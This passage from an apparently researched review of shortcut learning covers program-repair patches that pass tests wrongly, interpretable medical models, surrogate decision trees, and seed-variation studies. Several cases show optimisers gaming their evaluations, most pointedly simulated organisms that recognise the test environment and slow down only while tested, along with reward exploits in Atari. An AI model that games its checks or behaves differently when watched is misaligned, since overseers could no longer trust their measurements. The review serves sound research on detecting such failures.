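Researchers can see from the code how a candidate earned its score, so they can fix the scoring program and search again. Many people who use these methods see exploits as a routine part of debugging, and some evidence supports this view. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that in its GenProg cases, including the empty list and the deleted files, better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to programs that worked.

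Qi and colleagues tested this more systematically and got a worse result. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced one. The new runs gave 13 patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to catch these, GenProg found no patches at all.

Part of the reason is that GenProg could rarely have produced a correct patch. Qi and colleagues mention a later system whose possible patches include correct ones for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those. The scores also gave GenProg little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a partial repair usually scored no better than the original program.

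Writing extra tests automatically doesn't solve the problem either. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried two ways of doing this on 224 bugs. The extra tests often changed which patch the system produced, but they were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. A computer can easily generate new inputs, but someone still has to know the right output for each.

Sometimes a repair leads to another exploit. The 2018 collection describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a model that physicists had already checked carefully. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model to forbid this. The next search broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the project.

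In another of its cases, Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but some organisms then sped up only part of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He finally succeeded by measuring how fast the organisms copied themselves in the normal environment, where they had no separate test to recognise.

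*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) is a more recent example. It deals with singularities, points where a shape defined by equations crosses itself or has a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove them by repeating a standard step called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking, calculated from the shape, that keeps going down and can't go down forever. For some kinds of arithmetic, nobody knows a suitable ranking in four or more dimensions. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for one in a simplified version of the problem.

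In the first few runs, some candidates used information that changes with time, such as the number of certain surfaces the process had created so far. A ranking based on such a count can go down at every step without measuring whether the shape is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the candidates to a fixed list of measurements of the current shape and checked that each candidate always gave the same output for the same input. Over about eleven runs, Bérczi also improved the scoring, corrected some of the measurements, and added harder shapes whenever a candidate passed too easily.

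Eventually AlphaEvolve found a ranking with no violations on all 71 test shapes. Bérczi based a conjecture on it, then found a counterexample. Bérczi added the counterexamples and other difficult shapes to the test set, for a total of 100, and ran the search again. The new ranking had no violations on any of them. This is probably the best example here of a successful repair. Even so, the first perfect score was misleading, and Bérczi presents the new ranking as support for a conjecture rather than as a proof. Bérczi also says most of the time on the project went into working out what to measure and how to score it.

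*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a similar division of work. AlphaEvolve explores possible constructions, while the mathematician must design a score that reflects the intended mathematics and supply the arguments needed to prove a theorem from the experimental results.

The safest design keeps a strict final check separate from the score that guides the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for smaller upper bounds on this exponent. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. A separate program then recalculated the winning bound with exact fractions, rounding any approximated logarithm in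 the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was. A rounding error could therefore have misdirected the search but not produced a false record.

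## Decision trees, rule lists and additive models

Decision trees, rule lists and additive models are simpler than most programs because they have no loops and keep nothing in memory between steps. A reader can check every part of a small one. In the 1990s, researchers read a learned rule that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, so they decided not to try a more accurate neural network on patients.

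### How to read them

A reader of a decision tree starts at the top, follows the branch that matches the answer to each yes-or-no question, and finds the prediction at the end. Those questions and answers are the complete reason for the prediction. In a rule list, the reader goes down the rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

An additive model gives each fact about a case its own score and adds up the scores. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built one that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%, close to the average. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If all the other scores are zero, having both raises the total from −2.2 to about −0.85, which means a 30% risk of dying.

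The model uses 46 facts about each patient, and a graph shows the scores for each one. The graph for age is flat up to 50 and climbs fastest between 66 and 90. Doctors can compare each graph with what they already know. The model also scores ten pairs of facts whose effects depend on each other. For example, risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults.

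The graphs can also reveal oddities in the data. The one for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. The researchers checked the records and found no patient with a heart rate in that range. The records apparently gave every normal rate as 0.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States aimed to predict the risk of death for pneumonia patients, so that those at high risk could be admitted to hospital and the others safely treated as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods for the project, including neural networks, a rule learner and logistic regression, a simple additive model. According to Caruana and colleagues, the neural networks were the most accurate.

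The rule learner was less accurate, but people could read its rules. On one of the project's datasets, it learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but it was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

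The explanation is plausible, though Caruana and colleagues do not report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. The 46 facts about each patient do not include treatment, so no model could have accounted for it.

A held-out test would not have exposed the error. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe one of the datasets in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 9,847 chosen at random for training and the other 4,352 kept for testing. The asthma patients in the test set came from the same hospitals as those in the training set and had presumably received the same intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them would therefore usually be right, and correcting it would tend to lower its score, as with the skin-lesion network that relied on ink marks. More patients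 from the same hospitals would not have solved this kind of problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure.

The database contained only hospital patients, so anyone who used it to choose patients for home treatment had to assume that those who did well in hospital would do just as well at home. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed this out and planned to check the assumption with data that included outpatients. This general problem was visible before anyone read a rule, but reading the rule identified a group of patients for whom the assumption was probably wrong.

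Accuracy was also a poor guide because it gives equal weight to both kinds of error. The most accurate set of rules that Ambrosino and colleagues found classed 98.9% of the test patients as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. They then gave 30 times as much weight to classing a patient who died as low risk as to classing a survivor as high risk. The new rules classed 35% of patients as low risk, and only 1% of those died, the rate the doctors wanted, although accuracy fell from 90% to 45%. But the 1% death rate applied only to patients who were in hospital.

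### Editing the model

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern as well. They could have tried to fix this, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also get more intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

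About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on the 14,199 patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the model. One is to delete the asthma term, which doesn't change the average prediction because each term's scores average zero over the training patients. The other is to redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term is simpler, but it treats asthma as irrelevant, and they say that people with asthma are at much higher risk without hospital care. Redrawing the graph is therefore closer to the truth, but someone with medical knowledge has to choose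 the new score, since the data contain no patients who stayed at home.

An edit may also leave part of the problem in place. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs depend on which other facts are in the model, because many are correlated. Wheezing is one of the 46 facts, so its score may already include some of asthma's effect. If the researchers deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, the wheezing score could include even more of it.

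The readable model was at least as accurate as the alternatives. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the one who died the higher risk 85.8% of the time. The figure was 84.6% for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and 84.3% for logistic regression. This supports Rudin's argument for using interpretable models from the start, although the differences are small and any model scores higher on this test by making the asthma error.

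### Trees that imitate another model

The models in the pneumonia project made the predictions themselves. A surrogate tree only approximates the model that makes the predictions, so readers also have to consider its fidelity, which is how often the two agree.

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) introduced a way to extract such trees from any model that can be run. The program generates inputs that resemble the training data, records the model's output for each, and builds a tree that gives similar outputs. For each new question in the tree, it generates inputs that reach that point, so the deeper branches have enough data.

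To see whether a tree would reveal a known fault, they trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately included the time until recurrence as an input. This input gives away the answer, so a model that used it would score better on a held-out test. They repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data, each time extracting a tree of only seven nodes (questions and final answers). The time until recurrence appeared in all ten trees and was the first question in six.

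A small surrogate tree can leave out an input that has a weaker effect on the original model's predictions. In a similar experiment with models that predict students' grades, gender appeared in seven of ten trees. In the models behind those seven, changing a student's gender changed the predicted grade by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. In the other three models, it changed the grade by 0.11 to 0.32 points.

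High fidelity can also hide an important difference. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They compared their method with CART, a standard way to grow decision trees, and limited each tree to 31 nodes.

| Controller | Agreement with the original | Reward for balancing the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 200.0 |
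| Tree from the new method | 86.8% | 190.0 |
| Tree from CART | 83.8% | 35.6 |

The two trees agree with the original about equally often, but one balances the pole nearly as well as the original and the other hardly balances it at all. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, even though a few wrong pushes at the wrong moment are enough to drop the pole.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, which turns a controller into a decision tree written as a short Python program. One controller it was tested on was an expert's plan for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program took exactly the same actions as the plan, but it decides between two of the doses by subtracting the crop's biomass from a measure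 of nitrogen and checking whether the result is below −930.64. A reader who had only the program would have trouble seeing that it reproduces a simple timetable.

### Nail fungus and diabetes

Despite these limits, surrogate trees have led researchers to real faults. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues studied a random forest that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes from medical records. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree extracted from it predicted a low risk of diabetes if their records showed any of several other conditions, including nail fungus, and a high risk otherwise.

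A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients with one of these diagnoses had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them how to lower their risk. The researchers then checked the records and found that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one visit.

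As in the asthma case, care made a group of patients look safer than they would have been without it. If a clinic used the forest's predictions to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw care from patients who were benefiting from it. The evidence is good for a surrogate, because the researchers found the effect in the forest and the data as well as in the tree. A tree for a second healthcare provider showed a similar pattern.

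A more common way to explain a forest is to rank the inputs by their overall influence. That would have missed the problem, because none of the conditions in this branch were among the 40 most influential inputs. Across all patients, abdominal pain had a very slight positive correlation with high risk. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, the correlation was negative and about 12 times as large.

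The exact questions in a surrogate tree are less reliable. When the researchers extracted ten trees for the diabetes task, using 20,000 made-up inputs for each question, only 67% of the questions in corresponding places matched between trees. Checking an effect directly, as they did here, is therefore safer than relying on a particular branch.

### Network traffic

Security researchers train models to recognise attacks from network traffic. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a system that extracts a surrogate tree from such a model and produces a report on how far to trust the model. They applied Trustee to published models and showed how it can reveal shortcuts, misleading correlations and weaknesses on unusual inputs.

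*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee to extract decision trees from four models trained to recognise attacks. The trees all had the same questions at the top, and these relied on a number called time to live (TTL). Each packet of data starts with a TTL, often 64 or 128, and every router that forwards the packet lowers it by 1. The number therefore reflects the sender's software and distance, and it isn't a sign of an attack.

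The researchers traced the problem to the university network they had used. Because the network has a flat layout, almost all the machines that produced harmless traffic had exactly the same TTL. A model could get a good score by recognising these machines instead of attacks. Four different models relied on the same number, so the fault was clearly in the data.

As with the scoring programs in the previous section, fixing one fault exposed another. After the researchers dealt with the TTL problem, the next set of trees again shared a suspicious input, the limit on incoming data that the replying machine sends when a connection opens. This limit depends largely on the machine's software and settings. In a third round, the researchers found no obvious shortcuts, though they say they cannot guarantee that none remained.

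Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes BiasSeeker, a partly automatic tool for doing this, and reports hidden biases in public datasets of encrypted traffic. The tool's developers tested it on 19 datasets covering three tasks. They present it as a way to flag possible shortcuts rather than a universal fix, and recommend choosing inputs deliberately before designing a model.

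### Balancing a pole

The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the pole-balancing controller also revealed odd behavior. One tree had only seven nodes and amounted to a single rule: the cart moves right if the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071, and otherwise it moves left.

This rule is not symmetrical, though a good rule for this task should be, because the problem looks the same in a mirror. With a velocity of 0.1 and an angle of 0.05, the cart moves right. In the mirror image, the velocity is −0.1 and the angle is −0.05, so the cart should move left. But both values still pass the rule's tests, so the cart moves right again.

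The researchers trace this to the simulation, where the cart tended to move left at the start, so the controller had little experience of moving right. The tree with seven nodes is a rough copy of the controller, with a reward of 152.3 compared with the controller's 200. But the larger tree in the longer paper was also asymmetrical, which suggests that the asymmetry did not come from the rough copying.

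That tree also used the cart's position, which should not affect how to balance a pole. Each run had started from nearly the same place, so position was closely related to speed and the controller could use one in place of the other. Bastani and colleagues expect the controller to do worse from other starting points, but they did not test this. The rule is probably a shortcut, though nobody has shown it failing.

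### A submarine and a paddle

Kohler and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to neural networks that play Atari games. The program first fits a decision tree to the network's moves. The tree then plays the game, the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation the tree reached, and the program fits a new tree to all the network's moves so far. After ten rounds, the program keeps the best tree. Because the training data includes situations that earlier trees' mistakes led to, later trees can learn to recover from such mistakes, which matters in tasks like balancing a pole.

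The questions can compare two positions, such as the height of the ball and the height of the paddle. With up to 64 nodes, the programs scored at least as well as the networks in six of eight games. The researchers judged the programs by their scores, not by how often they made the same moves as the networks, so a program that plays well may not accurately describe how the network plays.

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine, and the game's manual says the goal is to rescue as many divers as possible. According to Kohler and colleagues, the game gives points for killing enemies but not for each rescued diver. Both the network and the tree program collected divers but didn't bring them to the surface. The researchers added one line at the start of the program to send the submarine up when a diver's position met a simple condition. The program then rescued at least one diver in 98.5%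 of games, up from 18.6%.

This is a large improvement, but rescuing one diver falls well short of rescuing as many as possible. This is more an exploit than a shortcut, because the points did not reflect the goal. More training with the same points would probably not have helped.

Pong, a simple version of table tennis, has accurate scoring but allows a shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated. Kohler and colleagues recount that Delfosse and colleagues found earlier in 2024 that agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues exposed this with a version in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, where many agents that played well in the ordinary game did badly.

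The program from INTERPRETER seems less dependent on the opponent, since only one of its six tests uses the opponent's height. The network behind it may not have relied mainly on the ball, though, because the two heights nearly always move together during ordinary play. A tree can imitate the network almost equally well with either one, and small accidents in the data can decide which it uses. When inputs are this closely linked, even a surrogate tree with very high fidelity can't show which of them the original model uses. Testing that requires separating the inputs, as the modified game does.

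The tree describes exactly how the program itself plays. Kohler and colleagues changed that one test to use the ball's height instead of the opponent's. The edited program played as well as before in the ordinary game and no longer got worse when the opponent stood still. Delfosse and colleagues had fixed the same problem by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

### When written-out rules are hard to follow

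People can misread even short rules. In their longer paper, Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about a surrogate tree and a rule list for the diabetes model. The students had to say which rules in the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only the first three did, because one of them would always apply to such a patient. Just 65% of the students answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree, even though the tree was much larger. A rule in a list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, and readers have to keep track of this themselves.

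Kohler and colleagues also ran a user study, in which 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's programs as easier to interpret than those from three other methods. Such ratings are weaker evidence than the students' answers, because people can believe they understand a program when they don't.

Around 1980, Ross Quinlan and others in the circle of the AI researcher Donald Michie used computers to learn decision trees for chess endgames. The trees were accurate, but chess experts could not follow them. An expert may understand every question in a tree and still not see what the positions at the end of a long branch have in common.

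Additive models can also be too large for anyone to check. In the same paper as the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Instead of checking every term, they looked at the predictions for three patients and sorted the terms by how much each one raised the patient's risk. This works well for explaining a prediction to a doctor, but nobody would see a misleading term that only affected other kinds of patients.

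### Choosing an optimisation algorithm

A person can read any single tree in a random forest, but a typical forest has a hundred or more. So researchers usually have to test how the model behaves instead of reading it, as Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) do in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*.

Many engineering problems amount to finding the input that makes some function as small as possible. Different algorithms suit different functions, so researchers train models to predict which algorithm will do best. The model's input is a list of measurements calculated from a sample of the function's values. In the main experiment, it predicted how likely one algorithm was to beat another.

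Both algorithms use only the order of the values. If three inputs give the values 1, 2 and 10, the algorithms search exactly as they would for 1, 5 and 6. Tanaka and colleagues therefore stretched and squeezed the values of the test functions without changing their order, which they call the Rubber Ruler Test. The right prediction stays the same, so any drop in the model's performance must come from its use of information that the algorithms ignore.

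A neural network's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23. The R² of a random forest and of XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, fell from 0.83 to 0.17. The neural network used 59 measurements, 36 of which do not change when the values stretch. A version that used only those 36 scored 0.45 on both tests. The full network also had those 36 but relied too much on the other 23.

One remedy was to calculate the measurements from the ranks of the values (first, second, third and so on), which gave an R² of 0.66 on both tests. When the researchers supplied both kinds of measurement, though, the score on the stretched functions was only 0.25. The original values gave better results on ordinary functions, so training did not favour the ranks. Adding stretched functions to the training set changed that and raised the score on them to 0.69, but it lowered the score on the ordinary test.

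The researchers can test the model without reading it because they know exactly which changes to the input leave the algorithms' output the same. Few tasks offer such an exact guarantee. For example, no one can stretch a patient's records and be sure that the risk of death stays the same.

The results also come from variations of just 24 standard functions. When Tanaka and colleagues left one of the 24 out of training and tested the models on it, every version, including those that used ranks, did worse than predicting the average. Much of the original score of 0.85 may therefore have come from recognising which of the 24 functions a test case belonged to.

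## How often shortcuts arise

Researchers have found shortcuts in nearly every kind of model they have read, but nobody can yet say how common shortcuts are overall. A few studies counted every training run, and they give some idea of when a shortcut is likely.

### Why striking cases give no rate

Researchers usually publish a case because it surprised them. Suppose 100 teams each read a model, and only the five that find a shortcut write papers. A reader will then find five papers about shortcuts and none about models that worked as intended.

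Researchers also choose tasks for which they hope to understand what the model learned, such as modular addition. Gao and colleagues chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. A model that mixes dozens of partly correct rules is less likely to appear in a paper, and nobody knows whether such models have more or fewer shortcuts.

"How often" also has several meanings: the share of training runs on one task that learn a shortcut, the share of tasks on which this happens, or the share of models in use that rely on one. If every run learns a shortcut on one task in ten, and no run does on the others, a researcher who studies a single task will report either 100% or 0%. Nobody appears to have counted shortcuts in a representative sample of models in use. D'Amour and colleagues found unstable behaviour in every application they examined, but they set out to provide examples rather than a representative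 sample.

### Changing only the seed

The clearest counts come from training the same model many times. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned (further trained) the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same copy of BERT and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

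On ordinary held-out examples, every run got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs where simple shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

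The seed therefore had a large effect on how heavily a run relied on word overlap, but it rarely removed the problem. Across all the kinds of sentence where word overlap misleads, the worst run scored 5% and the best 55%. On passives, no run got more than 4% right. For example, a model should not conclude from "the student was stopped by the doctor" that the student stopped the doctor. Trying more seeds would probably not have helped with passives.

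*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. The models that do better on these sentences and those that do worse lie in separate regions of low loss. If the weights of a model in one region are gradually changed into those of a model in the other, performance on the original task gets worse along the way. This may be why small accidents early in training have lasting effects.

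D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They trained it from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each of the five resulting models 20 times. Again, the held-out scores were within about one percentage point of each other, but the scores on misleading sentences varied widely. The researchers also fine-tuned the five models to rate how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation matched the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was largely unrelated to accuracy on the main task.

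Their results for images are less direct evidence about shortcuts. Among 50 copies of a standard image classifier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones. The seed clearly affected accuracy on pixelated images, but a network can fail on them without using any particular shortcut. The medical evidence was mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. Ten models for skin conditions varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but for most skin types chance could explain the variation.

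### Counting brackets or checking their order

In a more recent experiment, described in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every string in the training set was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every example right by checking the nesting or by counting. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on strings that had equal numbers of each bracket but were improperly nested, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. A network that counts accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

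All 270 networks got at least 99% of held-out strings right. On the new strings, they split up:

- 66 accepted every string, as pure counting would.
- 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, although only three rejected all of them.
- 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise.
- The other 158 gave some other mixture of answers.

The rule about the first bracket would get only about 75% of the ordinary strings right, so these 18 networks must have used something better on those strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they had seen. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the examples, often changed a network's score on the new strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

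*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that language models trained on an ambiguous grammar task kept switching between two competing rules with some random seeds, even though held-out accuracy was stable during training for every seed. The rule that such a run appears to have learned therefore depends on when the researchers stop training.

The evidence is thinner for newer language models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The seed affected how much the score rose, but fine-tuning raised it substantially in every case.

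There is also evidence that results are stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 points of grammar under 96 training configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. But if one seed in ten led to a different rule, a comparison of three seeds would miss it 73% of the time.

Larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But the study measured agreement on the next piece of text, not shortcuts. Two models can agree on almost all ordinary text and still differ on the unusual sentences that expose a shortcut, much as the copies of BERT did.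 None of these studies of newer models counted how many runs learned a particular shortcut.

### The counts side by side

The table lists these results beside the counts from earlier sections. Its last column separates solutions that give wrong answers from those that are merely unfamiliar.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | Wrong or only unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input | 105 of 110 failed on other inputs | Wrong |
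| Crutchfield and colleagues | Evolutionary searches for a majority rule | 280 of 300 found rules that expand blocks | Wrong |
| *In Search of netUnicorn* | Attack detectors trained on traffic from one network | 4 of 4 relied on time to live | Wrong |
| Charton and Narayanan | Networks for long Collatz steps, one for each base | 56 of 56 had no general algorithm | Wrong, though some were unfinished |
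| McCoy and colleagues | Fine-tuned copies of BERT | 100 of 100 scored 55% or less where word overlap misleads | Wrong |
| Li and colleagues | Transformers that classify brackets | 66 of 270 only counted | Wrong if the order matters |
| Li and colleagues | The same transformers | 18 of 270 went by the first bracket on unfamiliar strings | Wrong |
| Zhong and colleagues | One-layer networks that add modulo 59 without errors | 34% had circular embeddings | Only unfamiliar |
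| Wu and colleagues | Networks that combine shuffles of five cards | 45 of 100 fitted the reading well enough to guarantee 95% accuracy | Only unfamiliar |
| Nguyen | Seeds for multiplication modulo 113 | About 80% turned multiplication into addition | Only unfamiliar |

These shares can't be meaningfully averaged because they count different things. The last column also depends heavily on how the researchers set up each task. For example, Zhong and colleagues kept only runs that made no errors on held-out pairs, so a network with a shortcut was very unlikely to be counted.

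In most of the rows marked "wrong", the training data or the tests left out the inputs on which the shortcut fails. GenProg's tests rarely used the features that its patches removed, and the bracket networks never trained on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The shares in these rows mainly indicate what happens when nothing in training penalises a shortcut. They are weak evidence of how often engineers create such conditions by accident.

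A model that gets a bad result on most training runs may still be able to learn the right rule. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining steps learned separately. Most of the networks failed on new combinations, but a small number did well.

### The largest lead for a given size of weights

If several solutions fit the training data equally well, something else must determine which one a network learns. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use the network's margin to explain this for some simple networks that do modular addition. The margin here is the right answer's smallest lead on any input. A network can increase its lead by making all its weights larger, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. Wei and colleagues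 had earlier proved that, under very weak weight decay, the network with the lowest possible training loss has close to the largest possible margin.

Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one layer of units that square their inputs. They proved that when the margin is as large as possible, every unit uses waves of a single frequency. Each unit has one set of weights for *a*, one for *b* and one for the answer. At any frequency, the unit's contribution to the average lead is proportional to the product of the strengths of its three waves, while the limit on size applies to the sum of their squares. If a unit divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give. Other networks get every pair right without such tidy waves, but their margins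 are smaller.

In experiments modulo 71, networks with squaring units matched the theory closely. In networks with ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, most units were nearly limited to one frequency. The theory also predicts that every frequency will appear somewhere in the network, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used only five of 56. The theory therefore explains why waves appear but does not fully describe the networks that people have reverse-engineered. The researchers also proved and tested similar results for parity and for combining shuffles.

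The theorem does not cover shortcuts, because it assumes that the network trains on every possible pair, so any network with a positive margin is right on all of them. If the training examples leave some pairs out, the same pressure would presumably favour whichever rule gets the largest margin from the smallest weights, whether or not it is the intended one.

### When a general rule is cheaper than memorising

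In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use a similar idea to explain why a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general rule. They call a procedure efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Weight decay favours efficient procedures. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule already covers the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Weight decay should therefore favour the general rule once the number of training examples passes a critical point.

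This led Varma and colleagues to predict that if a network had already learned to add, and training continued on only a small part of its old examples, it would go back to memorising. They tested this with addition modulo 113 and found that accuracy on pairs outside the training set collapsed once the set was small enough. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as they had also predicted. They found the same pattern on several other tasks.

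The researchers then trained 200 networks on sets slightly above the estimated critical size, with between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs. At least six networks ended up with a mixture of the two procedures and got only some of the unseen pairs right. The experiments are good evidence for the theory on small arithmetic tasks. The researchers accept that the theory is incomplete, since grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They also accept that a realistic model contains many procedures with different efficiencies.

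Varma and colleagues compared general rules with memorising, and their reasoning suggests why more data often fails to remove a shortcut, though they did not study shortcuts. For example, the four-divisor test for primes is already right for every number below 121, so adding more of those numbers to the training set does not make it less efficient. Adding numbers such as 121 and 143 does, because the network would have to memorise them as exceptions. With enough exceptions, learning the general rule would be more efficient. On this account, the number of training examples that contradict the shortcut matters more than the total number.

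### Predictive features and available features

A network can also learn a shortcut that fits the training data worse than the intended rule. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). In a photograph of a bird, for example, the background may be less predictive than the bird but more available, because it covers more of the picture.

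The researchers made artificial data with two features. The intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal statistical classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more. When the two features were equally predictive, networks with ReLU units were more biased towards the stronger signal than networks without such nonlinear units.

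They also derived a formula for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. The network relies more on the feature with the larger value of

signal strength × *μ*

where *μ* is a number that increases with predictivity. It is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less predictive feature therefore comes out ahead if its signal is more than about 24% stronger. The formula gives only the direction of the preference, so a small difference in strength might have little effect in practice.

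Hermann and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of land and water birds. As the background became a better guide to the type of bird in the training photographs, the networks became less accurate on birds in front of the wrong background, and their accuracy fell much more than an ideal classifier's. Making the bird larger or removing the background's colour improved accuracy, as expected if availability matters. This is the most direct evidence that networks can use a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it.

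A shortcut's availability can be hard to separate in practice from how often it agrees with the right answer. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used its own measure of availability, which rose as the shortcut agreed more often with the right answer.

### Are shortcuts the default?

Models do not always learn a shortcut when the data permit it. The bracket networks' training data permitted counting in every run, yet only 2% of the 90 networks with two layers leaned towards counting. Many of the networks that came to check nesting did so long after their held-out accuracy had stopped improving. Still, Hermann and colleagues regard the tendency to learn shortcuts as a basic property of deep nonlinear networks, and every copy of BERT relied on word overlap to some extent.

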